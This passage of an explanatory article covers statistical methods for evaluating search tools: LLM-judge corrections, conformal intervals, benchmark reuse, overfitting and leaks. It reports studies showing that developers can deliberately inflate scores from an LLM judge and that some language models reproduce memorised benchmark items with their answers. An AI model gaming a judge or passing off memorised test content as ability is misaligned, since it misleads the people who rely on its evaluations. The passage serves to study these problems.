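The first term is large because the model isn't as good as its 90% agreement suggests. A model that passed every query would provide no information, yet it would agree with people on 85% of them. This model correctly labels only 24 of the 45 failures. If it disagreed with people on 38 queries instead of 30, it would still agree on 87%, but the corrected estimate would be slightly less precise than one from the human labels alone. If it disagreed on only 12, the fewest possible with a four-point gap, the standard error would fall to 1.2 points.

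Power tuning prevents a poor model from making the estimate less precise. It multiplies every machine score in the formula by a weight λ between 0 and 1. At 0 the estimate uses only the human labels, and at 1 it is the estimate above. The analyst picks the weight that gives the smallest standard error. *Towards a rigorous evaluation of RAG systems* (2025) explains that the result is therefore at least as precise as the human labels alone. In the example the best weight is about 0.63, which gives an estimate of 84.4% with a standard error of 1.71 points. Human labels alone would need about 437 queries to reach the same precision.

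The gain after tuning depends on the squared correlation between human and machine scores, ρ², which is 0.32 in the example. Arawjo gives a formula for the equivalent number of human labels, *n*/(1 − ρ²(1 − *n*/*N*)). The table applies it to 300 human-labelled queries and 10,000 machine-labelled ones.

| ρ² | Equivalent human-labelled queries | Standard error at 85% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 2.06 points |
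| 0.2 | 372 | 1.85 points |
| 0.32 (the example) | 437 | 1.71 points |
| 0.4 | 490 | 1.61 points |
| 0.6 | 718 | 1.33 points |
| 0.8 | 1,339 | 0.98 points |

Tuning narrows intervals more for weaker models. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) simulated judges that were right 60–80% of the time and found that tuned intervals were typically 35–55% narrower than untuned ones. In the example, they are only 7% narrower.

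*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses an older correction. It estimates how often the model passes a true success and how often it fails a true failure, then solves for the share of successes that would produce the observed machine score. In the example, those rates are 96% and 53%, and the corrected score is 83.0%. Its standard error is about 3.3 points, which is larger than with no machine labels, because the 53% is estimated from only 45 failures.

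Extra machine labels are more useful for the no-failure claim. If visa letters make up 0.8% of searches, the 10,000 machine-labelled searches will include about 80 on that topic, compared with two or three in the 300 labelled by people. If the tool fails on all 80, a model that detects 53% of failures will flag about 43 of them. It flags 12% of searches overall, so it would normally flag about 10 out of 80. The team can then have people check that topic.

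### The first tests on search collections

Oosterhuis, Jagerman and colleagues (2024) say in *Reliable Confidence Intervals for Information Retrieval Evaluation Using Generative A.I.* that they were the first to apply PPI to search. They also developed a method based on conformal risk control (CRC), a general technique for adjusting a model's predictions so that their error rate stays at or below a chosen level.

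CRC uses the probability that the model gives to each possible grade. If the model gives a document a 60% chance of being irrelevant (grade 0), 30% of being relevant (1) and 10% of being highly relevant (2), the expected grade is 0.5. To get a pessimistic grade, CRC removes some probability, say 0.2, starting from the highest grade, and rescales the rest to sum to 1. This lowers the expected grade to 0.25. Removing the same amount starting from the lowest grade raises it to 0.625. Scoring every document both ways gives a lower and an upper score for the search system. The analyst uses the human-labelled queries to choose the two amounts, so that the human score falls below the lower score in at most about 2.5% of repeated resamples, and above the upper score in at most about 2.5%.

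Oosterhuis and colleagues tested both methods on two TREC collections, Robust04 and four years of the Deep Learning track (TREC-DL). They used Flan-UL2, an open language model, to label the results of BM25, a standard keyword-matching method. They measured discounted cumulative gain over the top ten results, which is nDCG before dividing by the best possible total. Scores from the raw machine labels were far too high, with BM25 getting 12.93 on TREC-DL compared with 8.25 from human labels.

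The experiments split each collection in half, drew human-labelled queries from one half, and checked how often each method's interval contained the true score on the other half. The baseline was a bootstrap interval from the human labels alone.

| Method | Queries needed for 95%, TREC-DL | Queries needed for 95%, Robust04 | Width of interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap, human labels only | At least 40 | Not quite reached with 100 | Baseline |
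| PPI | Under 20 | Under 40 | Wider on TREC-DL, similar on Robust04 |
| CRC | Under 30 | Under 50 | Narrowest on both |

Oosterhuis and colleagues conclude that as few as 30 human-labelled queries are enough, which is a little optimistic for Robust04. Part of their method's advantage also comes from the weak baseline, which uses bootstrap intervals. Arawjo's simulations showed that these are often too narrow for small samples.

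PPI had little chance to produce narrower intervals here, because the method wasn't power-tuned and TREC-DL had 112 human-labelled queries but only about that many more for the model to label. CRC's narrow intervals apply only to the score on the particular queries in the other half, and would shrink to nothing with perfect machine labels. An interval for all traffic must also account for which queries were sampled. That would matter little with 10,000 unlabelled queries, but it matters with 112.

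When the researchers distorted the machine labels, the intervals became wider but still contained the true score at least 95% of the time. Once the labels were more wrong than right, both CRC and PPI did worse than the bootstrap. CRC can also give an interval for a single query, which PPI can't. Both methods need a labelling model that reports probabilities or that can be run several times to estimate them. The experiments covered only one labelling model, one search method and one measure.

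### A test in a shopping app

*PRECISE* (Divekar and Majumder, 2026) extended PPI to precision at *K*, the share of the first *K* results that are relevant. On Amazon's public shopping queries, Divekar and Majumder combined 30 human-labelled queries with 60,000 labelled by the model Claude 3 Sonnet. They report that the standard error for precision at four fell from 4.45 to 3.50 points. Divekar (2026) repeats this result in *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*. But another set of results in *PRECISE* gives 4.45 for the same combination, which is no improvement. The sampling distributions plotted in the paper come from only 50 samples of labelled queries, and a standard error estimated from 50 samples is uncertain by about a tenth.

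They then used the method to choose between two ways of rewriting queries in an Indian shopping app, where many people mix Hindi and English. Experts labelled 100 queries in two hours, and the model labelled 8,400. Under a strict definition of relevance, the first version's corrected precision at four was 5.0 points higher than the existing search's, and the second version's was 4.1 points higher. The first version also did better in a live experiment, where it raised daily sales by 4.07%, compared with 1.74% for the second.

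That is good evidence that rewriting helped, but weak evidence for the machine labels. The second version was slightly ahead on precision at one and two, and at four when partial matches counted as relevant. The 100 human labels alone had put the three options in the right order at four results, with a wider gap between the two new versions.

Divekar and Majumder advise against labelling more than about 100 queries by machine for each human-labelled one. In the running example, the gain levels off before that ratio. With 300 human labels, adding 3,000 machine-labelled queries gives the equivalent of 423 human labels, and adding 30,000 gives the equivalent of 441.

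### High agreement doesn't make raw scores safe

Many teams skip the correction. They check that the model agrees well with people on a small sample, then run significance tests on the machine scores as if people had given them. Arawjo simulated this for comparisons with no true difference, where a sound test would report a significant difference only 5% of the time.

For ratings on a scale of 1 to 5, the risk of a false positive was highest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, a level often described as almost perfect. It returned to normal only above 0.99. For pass/fail scores, higher agreement did reduce the risk. But with a Cohen's κ of 0.81, tests still gave false positives about 37% of the time. (Cohen's κ measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.)

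A likely reason is that agreement mostly reflects how noisy the labels are. With less noise, agreement rises, but a small bias towards one system also becomes easier to mistake for a real difference. If two search tools are equally good and their outcomes differ on a tenth of searches, the model's labels might still favour one of them by one point. With 10,000 machine-labelled queries, the standard error of the difference is 0.32 points, so a test would find a significant difference almost nine times in ten.

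Arawjo also gives a real example, using 860 essays by students learning English. Six models graded the essays, and their average grade agreed with human graders at a weighted κ of 0.66. The machine grades differed significantly between four essay topics (p = 0.0002), but trained raters' grades for all 860 essays did not (p = 0.47). After a PPI correction with 30 human grades per topic, the p-value was 0.31. Arawjo repeated the correction with 300 random selections of 30 essays per topic, and 3.7% of the repeats produced a false finding.

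The advice is to aim for a ρ² of at least 0.4, which corresponds to a κ of about 0.6, and to drop the model if ρ² is below 0.2. The running example, with a κ of 0.56, falls in between. A model in this range is still worth using if it costs almost nothing. At Pinterest's price, labelling five results for each of 10,000 queries would cost about a dollar.

Arawjo's software does not apply the correction with fewer than 15 human labels for each system, and Arawjo recommends at least 30. Fifteen is very few for pass/fail scores. If a model is wrong on a tenth of queries, there is a 21% chance that 15 queries will show no disagreement between the model and the human labels. The estimated error is then zero, with no apparent uncertainty. With 30 labels, the chance is 4%.

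The team must also adjust the model's instructions using queries outside the labelled set, because a model tuned on the labelled queries will look more accurate on them than on others. Divekar and Majumder, however, calibrated the model's confidence on the same labelled set they used to measure its error.

### Can machine labels replace people?

Some researchers think human labels are no longer necessary for comparing search systems. The dispute began when models were much weaker. *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023) found that GPT-3.5 agreed with TREC assessors on 90% of the documents they had judged irrelevant, but only 50% of those they had judged relevant.

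The main evidence that machine labels can replace human ones comes from *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues, 2024). The study had GPT-4o label the results of 77 TREC runs, then compared the rankings of those runs under human and machine labels on 27 queries. Kendall's τ between the rankings was 0.89 for nDCG over the top 20 results. Having people edit the machine labels, or judge only the results the model had not rejected, brought no obvious improvement. *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (2026) reports similar figures for a cheaper method. Its programs assign relevance labels without learning from human labels, and they reached a τ of 0.87 to 0.91 on four years of TREC queries.

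Supporters of machine labels also question whether human labels should be the standard. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) reports that sparse human labels often leave good systems tied. In 185 cases, only one of two measures matched annotators' preferences, and 72.4% of the time that was the measure based on machine labels. Human annotators are also inconsistent. *NormasTCU* (2026), which describes a Brazilian Portuguese test collection, found that only one human annotator's labels reliably reproduced the reference ranking of systems, and only on two of four measures. Machine labels gave rankings close to the reference for nDCG and reciprocal rank, but a related Brazilian study, *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026), notes that they did not do so for precision and recall at ten.

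Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, reanalysed the TREC data and found that rankings based on human and machine labels agreed much less for the best systems. For the top 20, τ was 0.51, so the two rankings ordered about a quarter of the pairs of systems differently. Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025), in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, explain that including many weak systems can inflate the overall agreement. In their own experiments, machine judges missed small but statistically significant differences.

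However, the low τ at the top is not strong evidence of bias. With only 27 queries, a second set of human labels might also have reordered 20 systems with similar scores, and Upadhyay and colleagues had no second set to compare with. Clarke and Dietz acknowledge that some of the disagreement could be noise.

Clarke and Dietz's circularity argument is stronger because more queries would not remove the problem. A model that labels results is doing the same job as a model that ranks them, so a system that ranks with a similar model will score highly for making the same mistakes as the judge. Clarke and Dietz simulated the extreme case by re-ranking every system's results with the judge's own labels. This improved the results by human standards, but the machine scores no longer matched the human ones. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 by machine labels but only 0.68 to 0.72 by human labels. Among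 the top five systems, the human and machine rankings were negatively correlated (τ = −0.40). They also showed that developers who know how the judge works can deliberately inflate a system's rank.

Oosterhuis and colleagues' data contain a similar case on TREC-DL. Under Flan-UL2's labels, a ranking by Flan-UL2 scored 23.73, while the best possible ranking by human labels scored only 17.44. Few real systems rely so completely on the same model as their judge, but Balog and colleagues found a significant bias towards rankers based on language models in general. They found no such bias towards AI-written text.

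The two sides differ mainly over which comparisons matter. Machine labels can separate strong systems from weak ones, but they are much less reliable for choosing between two good systems, especially if only one of them ranks with a language model. Neither side's rankings support a claim that a system meets a threshold, because that depends on the level of its scores. *Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection* (2026) found that machine labels raised nDCG by an average of 51% on a collection of financial questions, 17% on another, and almost nothing on a third. Some of that increase probably comes from relevant documents that human assessors never labelled, but an approver can't tell how much without more human labels.

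A high τ between rankings doesn't guarantee a large gain from PPI either, because the gain depends on agreement on each query. Upadhyay and colleagues found a τ of 0.89 when they ranked the runs across all queries, but an average of 0.55 when they ranked them separately for each query.

### The human labels must come from the same traffic

The correction is valid only if the human-labelled queries and the machine-labelled ones are random samples of the same searches. Divekar lists this as a limitation and warns that changes in traffic over time could weaken the correction. The shopping-app test covered only moderately frequent queries, which make up a quarter of search volume, although the rewriting also applied to the most frequent ones.

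*LLMs as Assessors* (2026) describes the goal of having people label only the queries where the model is unsure. That may produce better labels, but researchers can't use those labels to estimate how often the model is wrong when it is confident. For that, people would still need to label a random sample of the confident cases.

Synthetic queries can't replace the 10,000 logged ones either. If the model passed 95% of 10,000 synthetic queries, subtracting four points would give 91%, but that figure would mix the model's error with the difference between synthetic and real queries.

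PPI also can't correct for a wrong sampling frame. In the earlier example of a log that stores only searches with a click, the tool succeeds on 85% of logged searches, 45% of the fifth of searches missing from the log, and 77% overall. If both samples come from this log, the corrected score will be close to 85%, with a narrower interval than the human labels alone would give.

Drawing the larger sample from all traffic does not correct the estimate if the human labels still cover only clicked searches. Suppose the model labels 10,000 queries from all traffic. It passes 89% of clicked searches, which is four points too high, and 65% of the others, which is 20 points too high. Its overall score is 84.2%, and subtracting the four points measured on clicked searches gives 80.2%. The tool appears to meet the 80% threshold but is actually three points below it. People have to label some of the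 other searches to find the 20-point error. The team can then correct each stratum separately and weight the two results by their shares of traffic.

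## What happens when the same queries are used again and again

Labelled queries are expensive, so a team usually keeps its set and runs every new version of the tool on it. But the intervals in the running example assume that the 300 queries had no influence on which tool the team tested. Repeated use breaks that assumption, and the score then tends to be too high. It can happen in four ways:

- The team tries many versions and keeps the one with the best score.
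- Developers read the failed queries and fix them one at a time.
- Test queries, or near-copies of them, get into the data that trains the ranking model.
- After a failed test the team labels more queries, and it stops when the score passes.

### The best of 20 versions

Suppose the team builds 20 versions of the tool, each with a true success rate of 85% and independent results on the 300 queries. By luck, some will score 82% and others 88%. The highest of 20 draws from a normal curve is on average nearly 1.9 standard deviations above the mean. With a standard error of 2.06 points, the best score will be about 3.8 points too high on average. The average excess is about 2.4 points with five versions and about 5 with 100.

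An excess of this size can decide whether a version is approved. If the team tests 20 independent versions, each with a true rate of exactly 80%, the chance that at least one reaches the 254 successes required by the strict rule is more than one in three, compared with about 2% for a single version.

Real versions of a search system are rarely independent. Two independent versions at 85% would disagree on about a quarter of searches, but versions that differ in one setting may disagree on only a few percent. If the sample happens to contain easy queries, all the versions score higher, but this shared luck is as likely to be bad as good, so it adds no bias. Only luck that differs between versions affects which version scores highest. If every pair of versions disagrees on 10% of searches, the best score among 20 versions is about 2.4 points too high. If every pair disagrees on 2%, it is about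 1.1 points too high. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) lists this similarity between models among the reasons why reuse has done less damage than worst-case theory allows.

*Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) examined automatic searches for the best settings of a machine learning model. A search overtunes when it ends on settings that do worse on new data than settings it had already found. About 60% of the searches showed no overtuning.

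Choosing the top scorer is sensible, because a better version is more likely to come first, but it is a mistake to report the winning score as the tool's success rate. Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models based on users' votes, had this problem. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies could test many versions privately and publish only the best result. They counted 27 private versions from Meta before it released Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good and independent, the best score would be about two standard errors too high on average. Several of the researchers disclose that they work for Cohere, a competitor.

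### Fixing single queries and adding labels

Suppose developers read the 45 failures in the running example and write rules for 20 of them, such as one that sends "dad leave" straight to the parental leave page. The score rises from 85% to 91.7%. If each rule works only for its exact wording, and each wording makes up one search in 10,000, the true success rate rises by 0.2 percentage points. A rule that treats "dad" as a synonym for "parent" in every query might help many more people. The score on the 300 queries can't show which kind of fix was made, since both turn the same failures into successes.

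Adding labels after a failed test and checking again gives the tool more chances to pass by luck. This problem is harder to recognise because more data normally improves an estimate. Suppose the tool's true score is 80%, and the team checks the measured score after 300, 600, 900, 1,200 and 1,500 queries, stopping as soon as the lower end of the 95% interval reaches 80%. The tool has about a 7% chance of passing at some point, compared with about 2% for a single check. With ten checks, the chance is about 10%.

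A team can still add labels in stages if it plans the stages in advance and sets a stricter threshold for each. Medical statisticians do this in trials that they may stop early. With five equally spaced checks, requiring 2.41 standard errors at each check instead of 1.96 keeps the overall risk the same as for a single check.

### When each score shapes the next version

If the team fixed all its versions before seeing any scores, a standard inequality, given in *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015), would limit the likely error in those scores. The probability that any of *k* scores is wrong by more than ε is at most 2*k* × exp(−2ε²*n*), where *n* is the number of test items. For 300 queries, with 95% confidence, 20 scores would all be within 10.6 points of the truth, and 1,000 scores would all be within 13.3. These limits are loose, but they grow slowly with *k* because they depend on its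 logarithm.

That guarantee no longer holds once developers use earlier scores to design later versions, a practice researchers call adaptive reuse. In an extreme example, someone taking a test of 300 yes/no questions with hidden answers submits 300 randomly filled answer sheets, keeps the roughly 150 that score above half, and answers each question by a majority vote among them. Each of those sheets is right slightly more often than wrong on these questions, and the vote combines their small advantages. The final sheet will score about 71%, yet it would get only half of any new questions right.

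Blum and Hardt's defence, the Ladder, releases a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old best. Suppose the margin is five points and the first version scores 85%. Later versions that score 87% and 89% are also reported as 85%. One that scores 91% is reported as 90%, because the Ladder rounds to the nearest multiple of the margin. The reported score can rise only a limited number of times, so it gives developers little information about individual test items.

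When developers test *k* versions on *n* queries, the Ladder's error is at most of the order of (log(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3), however they choose the versions. For 300 queries and 20 versions, the full formula guarantees only that the best reported score is within about 46 points of the true one, which is too loose to be useful. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) improved the rate with a randomised Ladder, whose error shrinks in proportion to *n*^(−0.4). Halving the error then takes nearly six times as many queries instead of eight. A small team can still apply the Ladder's principle of ignoring improvements that could easily be luck.

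The Ladder relies on a single ranking. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) studied tests that report several criteria, which users may weight as they like. A version can then be the best under some weighting without setting an overall record, so the test reveals information more often. With a fixed number of criteria, the test size needed in the worst case grows with the logarithm of the number of versions. If the number of criteria grows in proportion to that logarithm, the size needed grows with the square root of the number of versions. Going from 100 to 10,000 versions doubles the logarithm but multiplies the square root by ten.

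They also attacked four benchmarks for language models, using archived results. Their program submitted thousands of random rules for choosing which of two models should answer each question, then combined the rules that received favourable feedback. They compared giving feedback only when a version set a new overall record with giving it whenever no earlier version beat the new one on every measure.

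| Feedback | Gap between reported and held-out score (90th percentile) | Attacks that came first on the reused test but not on held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Overall records only | 4.1 points | 49% |
| Profiles across several criteria | 8.4 points | 95% |

These are averages over the four benchmarks. The attacks were deliberate and used at least 2,048 submissions each, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development has the same problem. Still, many search teams see even more than these attackers did, because their dashboards show scores by topic and popularity and developers can usually read every failed query.

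### Fresh tests of image recognition

The best evidence on ordinary reuse comes from image recognition, where researchers had tested models on two collections of labelled photographs, ImageNet and CIFAR-10, for almost ten years. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets by repeating the original procedures, with the same image sources and the same instructions to labellers. The new sets contained 10,000 images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10.

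| Collection and model | Accuracy on the original test | Accuracy on the new test |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, top model | 82.9% | 72.2% |
| ImageNet, AlexNet (an early neural network) | 56.5% | 44.0% |
| CIFAR-10, top model | 98.4% | 95.5% |
| CIFAR-10, random features (an older method) | 85.6% | 73.1% |

Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on the new ImageNet test and by 3 to 15 on the new CIFAR-10 test, but the order of the models hardly changed. Recht and colleagues divide such a drop into three parts: an adaptivity gap from tuning to the old test, a distribution gap from differences between the old and new images, and random error. With 10,000 images, random error is about one point either way. Later models dropped less than earlier ones, which is evidence against tuning as the cause, since their developers had more chances to tune. Each extra point on the original test corresponded to about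 1.1 points on the new ImageNet test and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 test.

Recht and colleagues conclude that the new images were slightly harder, because they could recover the original ImageNet accuracies almost exactly by using only the easiest of their candidate images. This is a convincing argument against overfitting that grows with reuse. It is a weaker argument against a fixed amount of overfitting shared by all the models, since that would look much like a harder test.

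A search operator can separate the first two causes more cleanly by labelling more queries from an old log. Suppose a tool scored 88% on the familiar set but scores 84% on a random sample of this month's searches. The operator can then test it on previously unlabelled queries from the month that supplied the familiar set. If the tool scores 84% on those too, reuse probably inflated the 88%. If it scores 88%, the traffic has probably changed. With 300 queries in each sample, however, a four-point difference is only about 1.4 standard errors, so this diagnosis needs larger samples or a larger drop.

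### More than a hundred competitions

Kaggle hosts machine learning competitions and splits each hidden test set in two. Competitors see their scores on the public part throughout the competition, while the private part decides the winner. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues) compared the two scores in 120 competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. In most competitions, both parts were random samples from the same source, so a difference in distribution could not explain a gap between the scores. The paper found little or no overfitting, and even among the top submissions any effect was typically below one percentage point of accuracy.

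There were exceptions, mostly where the public and private parts of the test set were not random samples of the same data, or where the test set was very small. Three of the small sets had 300, 418 and 500 examples in total. Chance can produce a gap between public and private scores in sets this small, so a gap doesn't prove overfitting. In the smallest, with 90 public and 210 private examples, a model that was right 85% of the time would typically have a gap of about 4.5 points by chance alone. All the submissions used the same split, so chance would have affected their gaps in similar ways.

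### Does this carry over to 300 queries?

Most of these test sets had far more than 300 examples. Selecting the best of several versions inflates the score in proportion to the standard error, so an excess of half a point with 10,000 examples corresponds to nearly three points with 300. An excess of "less than one point" on a large test can therefore correspond to a serious problem on a small one. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum to protect against adaptive overfitting.

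One of their competitions is close to the running example. It scored 1,634 submissions on a public set of only 300 images, with 9,700 in the private set. It is not on their list of outliers, which is mildly reassuring. But the list is based on the average gap over all submissions, while selection inflates the top score.

In the ImageNet study, the models kept their order even though their accuracy fell by more than ten points. This gives some support for using an old set to choose between clearly different tools, but very little for using it to show that a tool exceeds 80%.

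### Signs of wear in search collections

In search, a familiar set can also favour systems that match the opinions of the people who labelled it. Parry, Fröbe and colleagues tested this in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* (2025) on the 43 queries of TREC's 2019 Deep Learning Track, which researchers have used heavily since. Eight retrieval researchers relabelled the results, with two researchers assigned to each query. They often disagreed with the original assessors, but the ranking of systems stayed much the same (Kendall's τ of about 0.90).

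The systems whose ranks changed most used large language models or were trained to imitate them, and they often fell. Parry and colleagues also ranked documents by the new annotators' labels and scored that ranking against the original labels, as if the annotators were a search system. This ranking had an nDCG of about 0.81 over the top ten documents, and the leading systems already reach 0.78 to 0.80. Parry and colleagues argue that a test collection can expire, because a higher score may only mean that a system has learned one assessor's reading of ambiguous queries.

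The warning is plausible, but it doesn't prove that the leading systems are overfitted. With only 43 queries, the ceiling of 0.81 is uncertain by about 0.05 either way. Some of the falls may have another cause, since Parry and colleagues suspect that one group of systems did worse because it was sensitive to the order in which it received documents. Relabelling old queries also can't show whether systems were tuned to the queries themselves, because testing that requires new queries.

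### Upgrades that break working queries

Reusing queries also has an advantage, because a team can see which ones used to work. In *RAGFlip*, Irankhah and Arif (2026) compared the keyword method BM25 with three newer search models on three public collections. They counted negative flips, which are queries that BM25 answered and the newer model did not. The table gives their results for success in the top five, with the range across the three newer models.

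| Collection | Queries | BM25 successes that the replacement lost | Net gain in queries answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 3,452 | 8.5–12.0% | 1,089–1,406 |
| HotpotQA | 7,405 | 2.6–3.3% | 785–829 |
| FiQA (finance) | 648 | 10.2–15.5% | 103–172 |

Every replacement was better than BM25 on average but failed on some queries that BM25 had handled successfully. If only the first result counts, the replacements lost 8.6% to 37.5% of BM25's successes. In the running example, the new tool loses 10 of the old tool's 245 successes, or 4.1%, which is a smaller share.

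The rates probably overstate the harm somewhat. Irankhah and Arif count a query as broken if the replacement returns no passage with a positive label, even if it found a good passage that nobody labelled. Replacing keyword search with a neural model is also a drastic change. When they only adjusted BM25's settings, it lost 2 to 4 of its 306 successes on FiQA at a depth of ten results, compared with 28 to 38 for the replacements.

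Combining the old and new rankings broke fewer queries, but sometimes also reduced the net gain. On Natural Questions, again with ten results, one combination cut the broken queries from 97 to 23, while the net gain fell from 1,177 to 873. An organisation whose staff rely on certain searches might accept a smaller gain to keep those searches working.

### Test questions in the training data

Some recent evidence of leaks concerns language models rather than search systems. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gave four models several solved examples and a test question, then let them keep writing after they had answered. Some reproduced other questions from the same test, with the correct answers. One, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, reproduced 96% of the problems in the programming test HumanEval, including a spelling mistake in the original.

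The researchers then counted every leaked item as wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last of the four models. This correction is harsh, since the model could surely have solved some of those items anyway. The drop shows how much of ERNIE's lead might depend on leaks, but the lower score doesn't measure the model's true ability.

They also gave two coding agents 89 familiar tasks with slightly changed requirements, and success rates fell by 13 and 16 points. As with the new ImageNet images, part of the drop may have occurred because the changed tasks were harder, so the copied spelling mistake is much stronger evidence of a leak.

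Test queries can leak into training even if the search team publishes nothing, because many ranking models learn from clicks in the query log, and the 300 test queries may come from the same log. Suppose the tool answers 90% of searches well when the query appeared in its training data and 80% when it didn't, and half of next month's searches will repeat training queries. The tool will then answer 85% of next month's searches well. A test on searches from the training month would give 90%, and a test with every repeated query removed would give 80%. The test has a leak if it contains more repetition than future traffic will, or if the model has learned from the test labels themselves. Repetition alone isn't a leak, because real users also repeat queries.

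In *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025) propose treating a test as leaked as soon as someone shares it online or sends it to a model. By that rule, asking an outside language model to label the queries leaks them. This seems too strict for a private set if the provider doesn't train on customers' data, but the team should check the contract. Sculley and colleagues wrote the paper at Kaggle, which has an interest in their conclusion that competitions are the best form of test, but their examples of leaks are still useful. In one competition, file timestamps revealed the answers because the organisers had processed the data in order of its labels.

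### Remedies and what they cost

A sealed set is one that developers never see. Someone outside the team keeps the queries and labels, runs the finished tool and reports only whether it passed. This prevents developers from tuning to individual queries, but they also learn nothing from the failures, so they need a separate set to work with. Sealing doesn't protect against repeated attempts, because each new version gets another chance to pass by luck.

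Limits on attempts and reported scores address that problem. Kaggle restricts how often competitors can submit and, to some extent, how precisely it reports scores. Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every result and allowing a company perhaps three private versions at a time. If equally good, independent versions were scored on 300 queries, the best score of three would be about 1.7 points too high, compared with 4.1 for the best of 27. These limits slow development, and Roelofs and colleagues question whether limiting reuse makes machine learning more reliable at all. That doubt is reasonable for tests with tens of thousands of examples, but less so for 300 queries.

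If the team splits queries at random into a development set and an approval set, "parental leave" can appear in both, so a fix for that query also raises the approval score. Splitting by query type, with all the parental leave queries in one set, tests whether improvements carry over to unfamiliar requests. But the approval set then lacks whole types, and its average no longer describes the traffic. Splitting by date is better for a threshold claim. The team develops on searches from before a certain day and tests on a random sample of later searches. This sample keeps the natural amount of repetition and reflects recent changes in what people ask.

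The most thorough remedy is to draw a fresh random sample for each approval. The team can try 20 versions on its old queries, choose the best and run only that one on 300 new searches. The new score is unbiased even if the choice was lucky, so if all 20 versions are truly at 85%, the winner will score 85% on average on the new sample. At a minute per label, judging five results for each of 300 queries takes 25 hours, or 100 hours a year for four approvals. Developers can use the old sample afterwards. The blog post *train test split* (2025) describes this as common outside universities, with old test data moving into training as new data arrives.

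Fresh samples also make scores harder to compare over time. If a tool scores 85% in March and its successor scores 87% on a different sample in June, the difference could easily be due to chance. To measure progress, the team should run both tools on the June sample. This allows a paired test but requires labels for both tools' results.

### A regression set and an approval sample

Software developers run regression tests after every change to check that what used to work still does. A search team can do the same with a fixed set of queries. The set should include searches that must not fail, such as "report an injury at work", and searches that exposed faults the team has since fixed.

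| | Regression set | Approval sample |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of queries | Important searches, past successes and repaired faults | Random draw from recent searches |
| Use | Every version | One approval |
| Access | Developers see everything | Developers see nothing until the decision |
| Result | A list of queries that have stopped working | A success rate with a confidence interval |

Reusing queries does little harm to a regression set, which is meant to find failures, not to estimate how often they occur. If the query "report an injury at work" stops working, the team has found a real fault, even if developers have seen that query a hundred times. But a pass means less each time, because developers may have tuned the tool to those exact words.

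An approval sample would do this job badly, because an important query that makes up one in 10,000 searches has only about a 3% chance of appearing among 300 random searches. The team could break the results for that query without noticing.

A regression set is just as unsuitable for approval. Suppose the team builds one from the 245 queries that the old tool answered well. The old tool scores 100% by construction, and the new one, which answers 235 of them well, scores 96%. Both scores are far above the tools' success rates on the full random sample. They also rank the tools in the wrong order, because the set leaves out the 20 queries that only the new tool answers well.
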